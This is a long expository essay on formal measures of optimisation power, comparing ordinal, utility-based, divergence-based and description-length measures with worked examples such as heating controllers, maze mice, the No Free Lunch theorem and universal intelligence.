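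The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitching and 0 to everything else. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) compares two programs that predict this robot. The first prints "twitch" repeatedly. The second models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movement with the highest utility. The second program is much longer but predicts no better. If the twitches follow a complicated pattern, the first program must be longer too, but Fernandez expects a program based on the robot's mechanics to still be shorter than the second. He doesn't prove this, though it seems likely for any robot that twitches for mechanical reasons.

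The best description also depends on how much time the observer has. A person could predict a chess program's next move exactly, even a blunder, by working through its source code on paper, but it's far quicker to ask which move would help it win. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to explain humans by their goals, because it could model a human brain as moving parts. Penalising complex orderings stops people from treating whatever a process happened to do as its goal, but the result still depends on the observer.

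Shah replied to Fernandez that, for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, but that this gives them no reason to fear it will take over the world. Another reader answered that the danger depends on how much optimisation power the best model attributes to the system, so a mouse can have goals without being dangerous.

### Is an ordering enough?

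All of this assumes that a ranking without utilities is the right starting point, and Altair thinks it is. In his comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering, and says he has never needed to put weights on the ordering to understand optimisation. In natural selection, random mutations arise and some die out. Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, computes which direction reduces the error and moves that way. He thinks agents need a utility function because they choose between actions with uncertain results, which neither of these processes has to do.

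Another commenter wondered whether even a ball rolling down a hill might have something like utilities. If it gets stuck in a large hole ten times as often as in a small one, perhaps the large hole should have a higher utility. But the commenter saw that it would be circular to derive the utilities from the ball's usual behaviour and then use them to measure how well it optimises.

Dovetail build on an ordering because it requires few assumptions. A theorem that requires only an ordering applies more widely than one that also requires utilities. But they acknowledge that an ordering shows only whether a system is moving up the ordering. Comparing how strongly two systems optimise takes a probability measure or a utility function.

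It is also hard to rank outcomes that unfold over time. Suppose one controller holds the room at X5 for five hours, while another takes it through X2, X3, X4, X6 and X7. The first does better on its worst and median hours, and the second on its best and final hours. We can't compare their averages, because the ordering gives the states ranks but no amounts to add up. Numbering the bands from 0 to 7 would give averages of 5 and 4.4, but only by assuming that all the steps between bands are equally valuable. We also can't just require that the state never get worse. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* describes systems that deliberately accept worse states for a while to reach better ones later, as an investor does.

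A defender of orderings can reasonably reply that only the final state counts. If the family still resents the cold first hour, that resentment is part of the final state and can affect its rank. But someone still has to decide when the final state occurs. For a ball that settles at the bottom of a crater, any late enough moment will do. A house that warms and cools every day never settles, and the steady controller wins if the measurement stops after three hours but loses if it stops after five.

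Altair's toolbox also includes a correction for systems that improve without help. It takes the bits gained between the start and a chosen time, then subtracts the average gain across a range of starting conditions. This separates the process's contribution from the general drift, but the user still has to choose the time. If several controllers start from the same state and face the same drift, the subtraction is the same for all of them and can't change which one scores highest.

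Uncertain outcomes are a harder problem for the ordinal view. Altair's example has five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best). One action gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D. Another gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which action is better. One could convert the states into bits and compare the averages. If all five states are equally likely by default, the first action averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second looks better.

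But suppose that the default probabilities of A to E are 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5. The first action now averages 0.65 bits and the second 0.60, so the first looks better, although the ordering and both gambles are unchanged. Comparing actions by their average bits amounts to adopting a utility function whose values come from the baseline. That is a poor way to choose between the gambles, because the default probability of E has no bearing on whether E is worth a 40 per cent risk of A.

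## Using a utility function instead of an ordering

Suppose three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely without optimisation. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Another gives an even chance of the worst or the best outcome, so its expected utility is 2. Optimisation power ranks the actions in the opposite order. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, so the first action scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The second scores 0 bits half the time and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the other half, for an average of 0.79 bits.

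This counterexample comes from *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The baseline expected utility, without the process, is 7/3, or about 2.33. The gamble falls below this baseline, yet it scores higher than an action that raises expected utility.

An ordering cannot correct this. If the utilities were 0, 1 and 4, the ordering would be the same, but the gamble would be the better action, with an expected utility of 2 against 1 for the alternative.

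The obvious remedy is to build the measure from utilities, but a utility function has no fixed zero or unit, so a number calculated from it may reflect only an arbitrary choice of units.

### Six requirements

*Optimisation Measures* sets out what a utility-based measure should do. The score is S(P₀, P, u), where P₀ is the baseline distribution, P is the distribution of outcomes that the action produces, and u is the utility function. E(P) is the expected utility under P.

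| Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Continuity: small changes in the baseline, the result or the utilities change the score only slightly | S is continuous in P₀, P and u |
| Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | S(P₀, P, αu) = S(P₀, P, u) for α > 0 |
| Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | S(P₀, P, u + β) = S(P₀, P, u) |
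| Zero for unchanged expected utility | S(P₀, P, u) = 0 if E(P) = E(P₀) |
| Strict monotonicity: higher expected utility means a higher score | S(P₀, P, u) > S(P₀, P′, u) if E(P) > E(P′) |
| Convex-linearity: a random choice between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores | S(P₀, λP + (1−λ)P′, u) = λS(P₀, P, u) + (1−λ)S(P₀, P′, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

The measure must be zero when expected utility is unchanged, and it must be strictly monotonic. Together, these requirements make it positive for improvements and negative for damage. Convex-linearity is included to preserve an analogy with information theory, in which the entropy of a source is the average information carried by its outcomes. A measure is convex-linear exactly when it is an average of scores for single outcomes.

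Optimisation power meets the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity but fails the other three. In the example above, leaving the world at its baseline scores 0.72 bits on average, when it should score zero. Optimisation power is also discontinuous at ties. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 towards 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, when its score drops to 0.58 bits.

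*Optimisation Measures* adds a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach from expected utility alone, and it shouldn't change much when an impossible outcome is added to the list.

### Why they lead back to expected utility

The central result, Proposition 1, is that a measure meets the six formal requirements only if it has the form

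S(P₀, P, u) = s · (E(P) − E(P₀)),

where the positive number s may depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. In other words, the score is just expected utility, with the zero placed at the baseline and some choice of unit.

To prove this, let v(x) be the score for reaching outcome x with certainty. Any P is a mixture of certain outcomes, so by convex-linearity its score is the average of v under P. By strict monotonicity, averages of v must rank gambles as averages of u do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions whose averages rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, so v = s·u + c with s > 0.

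In the three-outcome example, the middle outcome is exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst, so its value under v must also be three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. If it were any lower, some gamble slightly worse than the middle outcome would score higher.

The result must then be zero when P equals P₀, so the constant c is −s·E(P₀). Under the invariance requirements, s must adjust to the units of u, so doubling every utility halves s. Conversely, any formula of this form meets the requirements as long as s varies continuously.

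The proposition holds once we exclude total indifference, meaning a utility function that gives every outcome the same utility. If we admit it, no measure meets all six requirements. Suppose an action scores above zero, and we keep halving all the utilities. By invariance the score never changes, but the utilities approach total indifference, for which every action must score zero. The score would have to jump at the limit, which breaks continuity.

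The choice of unit remains open. *Optimisation Measures* suggests dividing by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, but this gives improvements negative scores for anyone who ranks those two outcomes the other way round. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes works for everyone who is not indifferent between all the outcomes. It gives the certain middle outcome a score of 0.17 and the gamble −0.08. Its weakness is that adding an outcome with utility −1,000 would cut the 0.17 to 0.0007, even if that outcome had no chance of happening.

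Two suggestions in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoid that problem. One divides by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which gives 0.39 for the middle outcome and −0.20 for the gamble. The other divides by the largest improvement possible, which gives 0.4 and −0.2, with 1 as the maximum. The first means dividing by zero if the baseline is certain, as does the second if the baseline is already the best outcome.

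*Optimisation Measures* takes Proposition 1 as moderately strong evidence that no cleverer unit would make the measure interesting, though the proposition doesn't rule one out. It does imply that the unit matters only for comparisons between different baselines or different goals. With the baseline and the utility function held fixed, all these measures rank actions identically, and under each of them, moving from the gamble to the certain middle outcome gains three times as much as the gamble lost.

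Those are the comparisons people disagree about. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two copies of one agent, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task. The copies should score the same if the score measures the agent, but the one with the easy task should score higher if it measures success. The reply was that the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimisation power, and that comparing different goals can be unfair. That seems right, but it leaves little use for the unit. Expected utility is enough when there is a single goal, and comparing two goals requires a common unit that can't be derived from the utilities.

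### Rates, shares and codes

Altair's proposal of 2012 concerns growth over time. He wanted a constant amount of optimisation to produce exponential growth in expected utility, much as a constant rate of interest does for savings. He therefore divided the rate of change of expected utility by its current size, ignoring the sign of the latter. *Optimisation Measures* adapts this to a single action as

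(E(P) − E(P₀)) / |E(P₀)|.

The certain middle outcome scores 0.29 and the gamble scores −0.14, which is the right order. But this measure is not invariant under translation. Adding 10 to every utility changes no choice, yet it cuts the 0.29 to 0.05. If the added constant brings the baseline to exactly zero, the score becomes infinite.

Altair's defence was that any optimiser's utility may have a natural zero, at the point where it has no resources and can do nothing. That may be a sensible fact to record about a company or an animal, but it is not part of the utility function, because no choice between gambles reveals it. The exponential growth also fails below zero. An optimiser that starts at a utility of −100 and keeps a constant positive score repeatedly halves its deficit without ever reaching zero.

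*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep Yudkowsky's logarithm and add the utilities. Where his measure takes a share of baseline probability, the new one takes a share of baseline utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome:

−log₂ [ Σ P₀(y)(u(y) − u(worst)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all outcomes ].

Using a utility function was meant to make coming second of three count for more when second place is nearly as good as first, but the formula doesn't do this. The worst outcome adds nothing to the sum, so the top two always account for all of it, and second place scores zero bits whatever its utility. In the running example, the best outcome scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits, and the gamble averages 0.40 bits, so the gamble now beats the certain middle outcome by more than before.

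The post itself identified a different fault, that adding an outcome with zero probability and terrible utility could make the score arbitrarily low. Such an outcome does change the scores, but it raises the score of the best outcome. With an impossible outcome at −1,000, the three real outcomes stand 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 above the worst, so each accounts for about a third of the total. The best outcome then scores 1.58 bits and the middle one 0.58, almost exactly as under the bare ordering. The terrible outcome makes the differences between the others negligible, which removes the information that the utilities were meant to add. A commenter suggested measuring utility from the default instead of the worst outcome, but the average gain over the default is zero under the baseline, so the formula would divide by zero.

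In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), John Wentworth connects utilities to bits through codes. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to outcomes assumed to be more likely, using −log₂ Q(x) bits for an outcome x with assumed probability Q(x). Wentworth makes Q(x) higher for better outcomes. With base 2, Q(x) is proportional to 2^u(x).

For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, which sum to 25. The description lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. The average length under a distribution P, using a code made for Q, is the cross-entropy. It is 2.31 bits for the baseline and 1.64 bits for the certain middle outcome, which is 0.67 bits less. For the gamble, it is 0.33 bits more than the baseline. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising average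 description length.

But these savings are just the differences in expected utility, so they have the same arbitrary unit. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 doubles the saving for the middle outcome to 1.33 bits. Wentworth's quantity, measured as a saving against the baseline, meets every requirement except invariance under positive scaling. His general formula includes a scale factor for the utilities, which the utilities themselves don't determine. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a later measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, avoids the problem by fitting the scale to the behaviour.

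A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a case in which Wentworth's saving doesn't depend on how narrow the target is. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and someone dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Naming a state takes 100 bits, and naming a liked one takes 99.58, so reaching a liked state barely narrows down the possibilities. The saving can still be any size. If liked states are worth 1 and disliked ones 0, it is 0.25 bits. If liked states are worth 1,000 instead, it is 250 bits, more than the 100 needed to name any state. The saving can be this large because the code gives each disliked state a description about 1,100 bits long.

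### The least disturbance that would do as well

*Optimisation Measures* favours a measure suggested by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. It defines an action's disturbance as how far the action moves the probabilities from the baseline, whether for better or worse. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count.

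The post measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes from P with a code made for Q. For an improvement, Garrabrant's score is the minimum of D(P₀‖Q) over all distributions Q with E(Q) ≥ E(P).

With two outcomes, an even baseline and an action that gives a 0.9 chance of the better one, the cheapest Q is the action's own distribution. The score is

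½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits.

With three outcomes, the Q that disturbs the baseline least can be quite different from what the action did. Forcing the middle outcome is an infinite disturbance by this definition, because it rules out two outcomes that the baseline allows. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes give the same expected utility of 3 and are only 0.14 bits from the baseline. Forcing the middle outcome therefore scores 0.14 bits.

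For a harmful action, the score is minus the least disturbance that would return expected utility to the baseline, with the divergence taken from the action's distribution. The gamble scores −0.02 bits. Harm and benefit are not scored symmetrically. In the two-outcome case, a 0.9 chance of the worse outcome scores −0.53 bits, where a symmetric treatment would give −0.74. In the post, this score is meant for accidental damage. The suggested alternative for deliberate harm is the least disturbance needed to do as badly, which would restore the symmetry.

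Garrabrant's measure violates only convex-linearity. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide between the 0.9 action and doing nothing. The chance of the better outcome is then 0.7, which scores 0.13 bits, whereas the average of the two separate scores is 0.37 bits. They differ because the measure assigns a score to a whole distribution rather than to each outcome. An observer who has seen the process act only once must therefore guess how reliable it is before calculating the score.

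That guess can change the score enormously, because a process certain to produce the best outcome scores infinity. The term for the worse outcome becomes ½ log₂(0.5/0), which is infinite, and no distribution with a lower score does as well. If the observer took the observed success rate as the true probability, a process that had succeeded ten times out of ten would score infinity, while one with a single failure in ten would score 0.74 bits.

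*Optimisation Measures* allows for other measures of disturbance, and the simplest change is to reverse the divergence and minimise D(Q‖P₀). The 0.9 action then scores

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits,

and certainty of the better outcome scores 1 bit. The two directions disagree most about reliability. Raising the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the original score from 0.74 to 2.33 bits and the reversed one only from 0.53 to 0.92.

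The reversed version fits better with treating optimisation power as evidence. D(Q‖P₀) is the average evidence against the baseline that each observation provides when the outcomes come from Q. A success that the baseline would produce half the time can provide only 1 bit. When a single outcome is best, a process certain to produce it scores −log₂ P₀(best), which is exactly that outcome's optimisation power. Someone who cares about rare failures, as an airline does, might still reasonably prefer the original direction.

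Here are the scores for the running example, with the formal requirements that each measure fails.

| Measure | Middle for certain | Even gamble | Best for certain | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.58 | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Share of baseline utility | 0 | 0.40 | 0.81 | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Altair's relative change | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.71 | translation |
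| Wentworth's saving | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1.67 | positive scaling |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 0.14 | −0.02 | infinite | convex-linearity |

The last three measures necessarily put the actions in the same order, because strict monotonicity alone makes a measure rank actions by expected utility when the baseline and utility function are fixed. Garrabrant's measure changes the spacing between actions but not their order.

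In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had briefly suggested an alternative that uses a utility function to score a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. If the plans are all the gambles on the three outcomes, spread evenly, a quarter of them have an expected utility of at least 3, so the certain middle outcome scores 2 bits. Two thirds have at least 2, so the even gamble scores 0.58 bits. This ranks the two correctly, and changing the units of utility makes no difference. But this requires a new baseline, over plans instead of outcomes, and there is no obvious reason to count every gamble equally. A planner who could think of only ten plans would get quite different scores.

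### Difficulty or desirability

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* doubted that a measure should follow expected utility. Suppose someone who wants to maximise income can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under strict monotonicity, the job scores higher, though the robbery is surely harder to pull off. Perhaps optimisation power should track how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is.

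One of the post's writers called this very reasonable but offered the opposing intuition that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. A bank robbery isn't very impressive if the robber neither enjoys it nor makes much money from it. The writer also suggested, as an afterthought, that how desirable a result is may indicate how many options a person had, since people choose by desirability rather than difficulty.

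The objection applies to Yudkowsky's measure too. Suppose that without any effort the person would end up with the job half the time, with the proceeds of a successful robbery one time in a thousand, and with nothing otherwise. The job scores 1 bit. The robbery scores just under 1 bit, because outcomes at least as good as it have a total probability of 0.501. Yet the robbery is improbable enough to carry about 10 bits of surprise.

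Garrabrant's approach helps here because it measures disturbance and optimisation separately. The robbery is a large disturbance that achieves no more than a small one could have. An observer could report both numbers, and the gap between them would measure how much of the effort went into something the stated goal didn't require. A large gap might also be reason to doubt that income was the robber's goal. Neither number measures difficulty in the sense of work done, for the same reasons as with optimisation power.

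### Several steps

Most processes act more than once, and *Optimisation Measures* calls sequences the most promising direction for further work. It suggests, among other things, that if a process takes the world from P₀ to P₁ and then to P₂, the score for the whole change should equal the sum of the scores for the two steps, with P₁ as the baseline for the second.

Together with the six requirements, this condition settles part of what Proposition 1 left open. The whole journey is measured in the unit for baseline P₀, while the step from P₁ is measured in the unit for baseline P₁. The totals can agree for every journey only if the two units are the same, so the unit can't depend on the baseline. That rules out dividing by the baseline's standard deviation or by the largest possible improvement. For example, if a process closes half the gap to the best outcome and then half of what remains,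 dividing by the largest possible improvement gives each step a score of 0.5, for a total of 1, although the process has closed only three quarters of the gap. The measure must therefore be the gain in expected utility, in a unit that depends only on the goal.

Garrabrant's measure isn't additive either. Raising the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step scores 0.74 bits, but stopping at 0.7 on the way scores 0.13 and then 0.22, a total of 0.35. In forty steps of one percentage point, the total falls to about 0.016 bits. Small changes in probability have very small divergences, so anyone who scored natural selection generation by generation would find almost no optimisation, even if the overall change was large.

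Another possible condition is based on Shannon's rule that the information in two independent events is the sum of the information in each. Suppose two houses each go from an even chance of a warm room to a 0.9 chance, and that the utilities of the two rooms add. Under Garrabrant's original measure, the improvements score 0.74 bits each when scored separately, or 1.47 together. Scored as a single project, they come to only 1.25, because another distribution over both houses has the same expected utility but diverges less from the starting one. The reversed divergence gives 1.06 bits for the project, which is exactly twice the score for one house. The scores add in this case because the two houses are alike. If one controller had done far better than the other, dividing the same total improvement differently between the houses would give a smaller divergence, and the joint score would again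 be less than the sum.

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) considers another way to score a sequence, which is to convert each state into bits and add them up over time. The baseline can come from a reference agent, such as one that does nothing, and can change from moment to moment. Later bits can count for less than earlier ones. The post notes that this turns optimisation into reward maximisation, the standard problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a number at each step and tries to maximise the total. It argues that if measuring optimisation leads back to rewards, it is doubtful how useful the bare ordering was.

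Of the two heating controllers from the discussion of orderings, one held the room at X5 for five hours, and the other took it through X2, X3, X4, X6 and X7. Under the equal-chance baseline, the steady controller scores 7.08 bits and the climbing one 7.09, so the steady one loses the clear lead it had when the bands were worth 0 to 7. If each hour counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the steady controller is ahead again, by 5.8 bits to 5.3. The temperatures and the family's ordering are the same in all three comparisons, so the winner depends on how much each band is worth and how soon the family wants to be warm.

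## Choosing the situations in which a process is tested

A mouse enters a T-shaped maze with a piece of cheese in one of its two arms. The cheese is on the left with probability q and on the right otherwise. A left-turner mouse always goes left, while a cheese-seeker mouse goes wherever the cheese is. The baseline is a mouse that turns at random, which finds the cheese half the time and goes left half the time, whatever q is.

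If the ordering ranks getting the cheese above missing it, getting it scores 1 bit and missing it scores zero. The cheese-seeker averages 1 bit. The left-turner gets the cheese only when it is on the left, so it averages q bits. If the ordering ranks left above right and ignores the cheese, the left-turner averages 1 bit and the cheese-seeker averages q bits.

| Mouse | Ranked by cheese | Ranked by "left is better" |
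|---|---|---|
| Left-turner | q bits | 1 bit |
| Cheese-seeker | 1 bit | q bits |

The ordering determines which of these two mice scores higher, and the size of the gap depends on the input distribution. The gap is half a bit at q = 0.5 and a hundredth of a bit at q = 0.99. At q = 1 the mice behave identically, so they score the same under any ordering. Averaged over the two orderings, each mouse scores (1 + q)/2, which is a simple example of the tie that results from averaging over every ranking.

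When the cheese-seeking mouse is less reliable, the choice of inputs alone can determine which mouse scores higher. Suppose a third mouse turns towards the cheese only seven times in ten, whichever side it is on. When outcomes are ranked by cheese, this mouse averages 0.7 bits at every q. If the cheese is on the left half the time, the left-turner averages only 0.5 bits, but if it is on the left nine times in ten, the left-turner averages 0.9. An experimenter who put the cheese on the left that often out of habit would conclude that the left-turner is better at finding cheese, even though it ignores where the cheese is.

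A short trial can mislead in the same way. At q = 0.95, there is a 36 per cent chance that the cheese is on the left in every run of a twenty-run trial, in which case the left-turner and the cheese-seeker behave identically throughout.

### One outcome, the average or the worst case

Yudkowsky's formula scores a single achieved outcome. A reader of Armstrong's criticisms thought this was like crediting a lottery winner with good judgement, since buying a ticket loses money on average. The reader proposed scoring the average or worst result across a set of starting states instead. Armstrong replied that one can treat "buy a lottery ticket" as the outcome and score it by its low expected value. That accounts for chance within one situation, but not for the differences in the mice's scores, which arise because the experimenter varies the situation.

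Calculating a worst-case score requires only a list of the situations, while calculating an average also requires knowing how often each one occurs. If outcomes are ranked by cheese and scores are averaged over the mouse's own unreliability, the worst-case scores are 1 bit for the cheese-seeker, 0.7 for the mouse with a cold and zero for the left-turner. These scores are the same for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so they don't depend on the experimenter's habits. But a single situation in which no mouse can succeed removes all the differences. If the list includes a maze in which the cheese is under glass, all three worst-case scores are zero, while the averages barely change as long as that maze is rare.

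The average and the worst case can also differ on which process is stronger. The heating controller brought the living room to X7 on mild nights, for 3 bits, and to X4 on bitter ones, for 1 bit. Suppose a heat pump brings it to X5 every night, for 1.42 bits. The heat pump has the better worst case, but the controller has the better average unless more than 79 per cent of nights are bitter. Choosing between the two systems requires knowing how much a bitter night matters compared with a mild one, which an ordering of temperatures doesn't specify.

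### Position and skill

Armstrong observed that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. Likewise, a naive search program spread across the internet has more power than a much better program running on Colossus, a 1940s computer. He didn't regard this as a fault, because he wanted to measure how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it might be elsewhere.

Someone who does want to separate skill from position has to imagine people changing places. Here are some invented scores:

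| Person | On the throne | In the fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fool | 12 bits | 2 bits |
| Genius | 20 bits | 5 bits |

The fool is king and scores 12 bits, while the genius is a peasant and scores 5. If both held the same position, the genius would outscore the fool, by 8 bits as king and by 3 as peasant. The lead depends on the position, so skill has no single value. Averaging over positions gives one, but someone must first decide how much weight each position gets. With equal weights, the genius leads by 5.5 bits. If positions are weighted by how often they occur, the lead is close to 3 bits, because kings are rare.

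Another way to remove the king's advantage is to use a typical person on the throne as the baseline, instead of an empty throne. If that person would do at least as well as the fool half the time, the fool's score falls from 12 bits to 1. But this measures only how well someone performs as king.

Armstrong's other example is a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet. He says it has more optimisation power than the same system embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. A reader objected that a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target, so it should take more optimisation. The reader is counting the bits that a success would score, while Armstrong is counting the bits that the system actually scores, which are few if it usually fails.

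Armstrong thought the system with the harder goal might well be the more dangerous one, so he also considered scoring a system while people try to stop it. A very capable system with an almost impossible goal would still score close to zero. He wondered whether the difference between a system's scores with and without opposition would be a better measure. But a small difference could mean either that opposition hardly hinders the system or that the system achieves almost nothing even without opposition.

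One critic in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* complained that the measure applies to one problem at a time, although its name suggests a general ability. Another participant recalled a suggestion to measure the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a canonical set of environments, but said this was a long way from a formal definition. A third imagined putting several optimisers in a room and seeing which one remains, or whose goal the room ends up satisfying. This participant recognised that such a ranking makes sense only if optimisers ranked far apart nearly always finish in the expected order. The gene variants that displace one another in a circle cannot be ranked this way. The room is also only one particular test, and it might suit a fighter better than a planner.

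### A target reached from many starting points

Flint's 2020 definition makes the variety of situations part of optimisation, because it requires a system to reach a small target from a wide range of starting points, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances. In the heated house, the target might be a living room between 19 and 21 degrees, the basin every starting temperature from 0 to 24, and the disturbance a window left open for ten minutes.

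This definition excludes lucky results. A room that is at 20 degrees only because the night was warm would not have reached that temperature from other starting temperatures or on a colder night.

The observer still has to choose the target. An unheated house in January fails the test if the target is 20 degrees but passes if the target is the outdoor temperature, because it cools to that temperature from any warmer start and does so again after a fire has warmed it.

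The choice of disturbances matters too. If the experimenter moves the cheese out of the left arm while the cheese-seeker is walking, it turns round and follows the cheese. The cheese-seeker withstands this disturbance if the target is "at the cheese", but fails if the target is "in the left arm". The left-turner does the reverse. An observer who always starts with the cheese on the left and never moves it finds that both mice reach both targets.

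An observer who wants a number as well as a yes or no can measure how much the system narrows the range of temperatures. Going from 25 starting degrees to three target degrees is a reduction of log₂(25/3), or 3.1 bits. If the basin extends down to −15, there are 40 starting degrees and the figure for the same controller is 3.7 bits. Flint's definition reduces the role of luck, but the observer still decides what counts as a fair test, including the range of starting temperatures, how long the room has to settle and whether the system includes the gas supply.

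### All problems at once

An observer who doesn't want to favour any situation might include all of them and count them equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods then perform equally well. In their framework, a problem assigns a value to every point in a search space. A method evaluates one point, learns its value and uses what it has learned to choose the next. Take any two methods a₁ and a₂, any number m of evaluations and any list d of values that might turn up. Then

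Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible problems f.

An example with three points, A, B and C, shows how this works. Each point has the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. The aim is to find a 1 in two evaluations. A fixed method always evaluates A and B. An adaptive method evaluates A first, then B if A is 1 or C if A is 0.

| Values at A, B, C | Fixed method | Adaptive method |
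|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | misses | misses |
| 0, 0, 1 | misses | finds a 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | finds a 1 | misses |
| 0, 1, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1 at A (four problems) | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |

Both methods succeed on six of the eight problems, as does every other method that evaluates two distinct points. Whatever values a method has found so far, half of the problems that fit them have a 1 at any given unevaluated point and half have a 0, so those values don't help it choose which point to evaluate next. The four possible pairs of values are equally common, and three of them contain a 1.

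Wolpert and Macready conclude that, averaged over all possible problems, a method that always climbs is no better at finding the highest value than one that always descends. Any method that beats random search on some problems must lose to it on others.

The theorem requires a finite number of points and possible values, as on a digital computer. Only distinct evaluations count, so a method that evaluates A twice has made one evaluation and finds a 1 on only half of the problems. Performance must depend only on the values found, so the theorem doesn't cover running time. It also doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which use the values of partial solutions. It does cover methods that choose points partly at random, provided they never return to a point.

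Weighting all problems equally is sufficient, but not necessary, for a search to have the same chance of finding a 1 whichever two points it evaluates. If each of the three points independently has a 1 with probability 0.1, evaluating any two has a 19 per cent chance of finding a 1. If exactly one point has a 1, and each is equally likely to be that point, the chance is two thirds.

The usual reply is that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible functions. For example, nearby points tend to have similar values. Suppose A and B are neighbours that always have the same value, which leaves four equally likely problems. The fixed method then wastes its second evaluation and succeeds half the time, while the adaptive method still succeeds three quarters of the time.

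Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face are never evenly distributed. They describe a method's performance as how well the method matches the distribution of problems. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Years of research have produced methods that suit the versions researchers care about. But they add that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular method, because one has to know what the structure is and build it into the method. If one pair of points always agrees, but it is equally likely to be any of the three pairs, the fixed and adaptive methods both succeed two thirds of the time. Wolpert and Macready also warn against generalising from a method's results on a few sample problems.

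The theorem shows that a method's average strength is worth reporting only after someone specifies the problems. It doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice. We can't treat the input distribution as a source of bias and remove it by testing on everything, because that would also remove the differences between methods.

Statistics other than the average can distinguish methods that have the same average performance. Wolpert and Macready consider a method that beats another by a wide margin on a few problems and loses narrowly on many. It might win by 9 points on one problem and lose by 1 point on each of nine others. The average difference is zero, but someone who wants to avoid a large loss has reason to choose it. Wolpert and Macready described their understanding of such comparisons as very preliminary.

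### Weighting environments by simplicity

If equal weights make every method equal, the next step is to find unequal weights that don't simply reflect one observer's interests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed weighting situations by how simple they are. In their framework an agent interacts with an environment, which sends it observations and rewards in response to its actions. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

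Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because an agent that doesn't know its environment needs a way to choose between explanations that fit what it has seen. Intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple explanations. For example, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

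They also had a reason not to judge an agent by a single success. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "yes", except that at the thirteenth note he shoots a player who says "yes". A player too dull to see the pattern might say "no" there and survive, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer given what the players knew.

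A complex environment can be easy. One with a very rich structure might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Each environment's weight depends on the length of its description, because the agent needs a model of its surroundings before it knows which parts matter.

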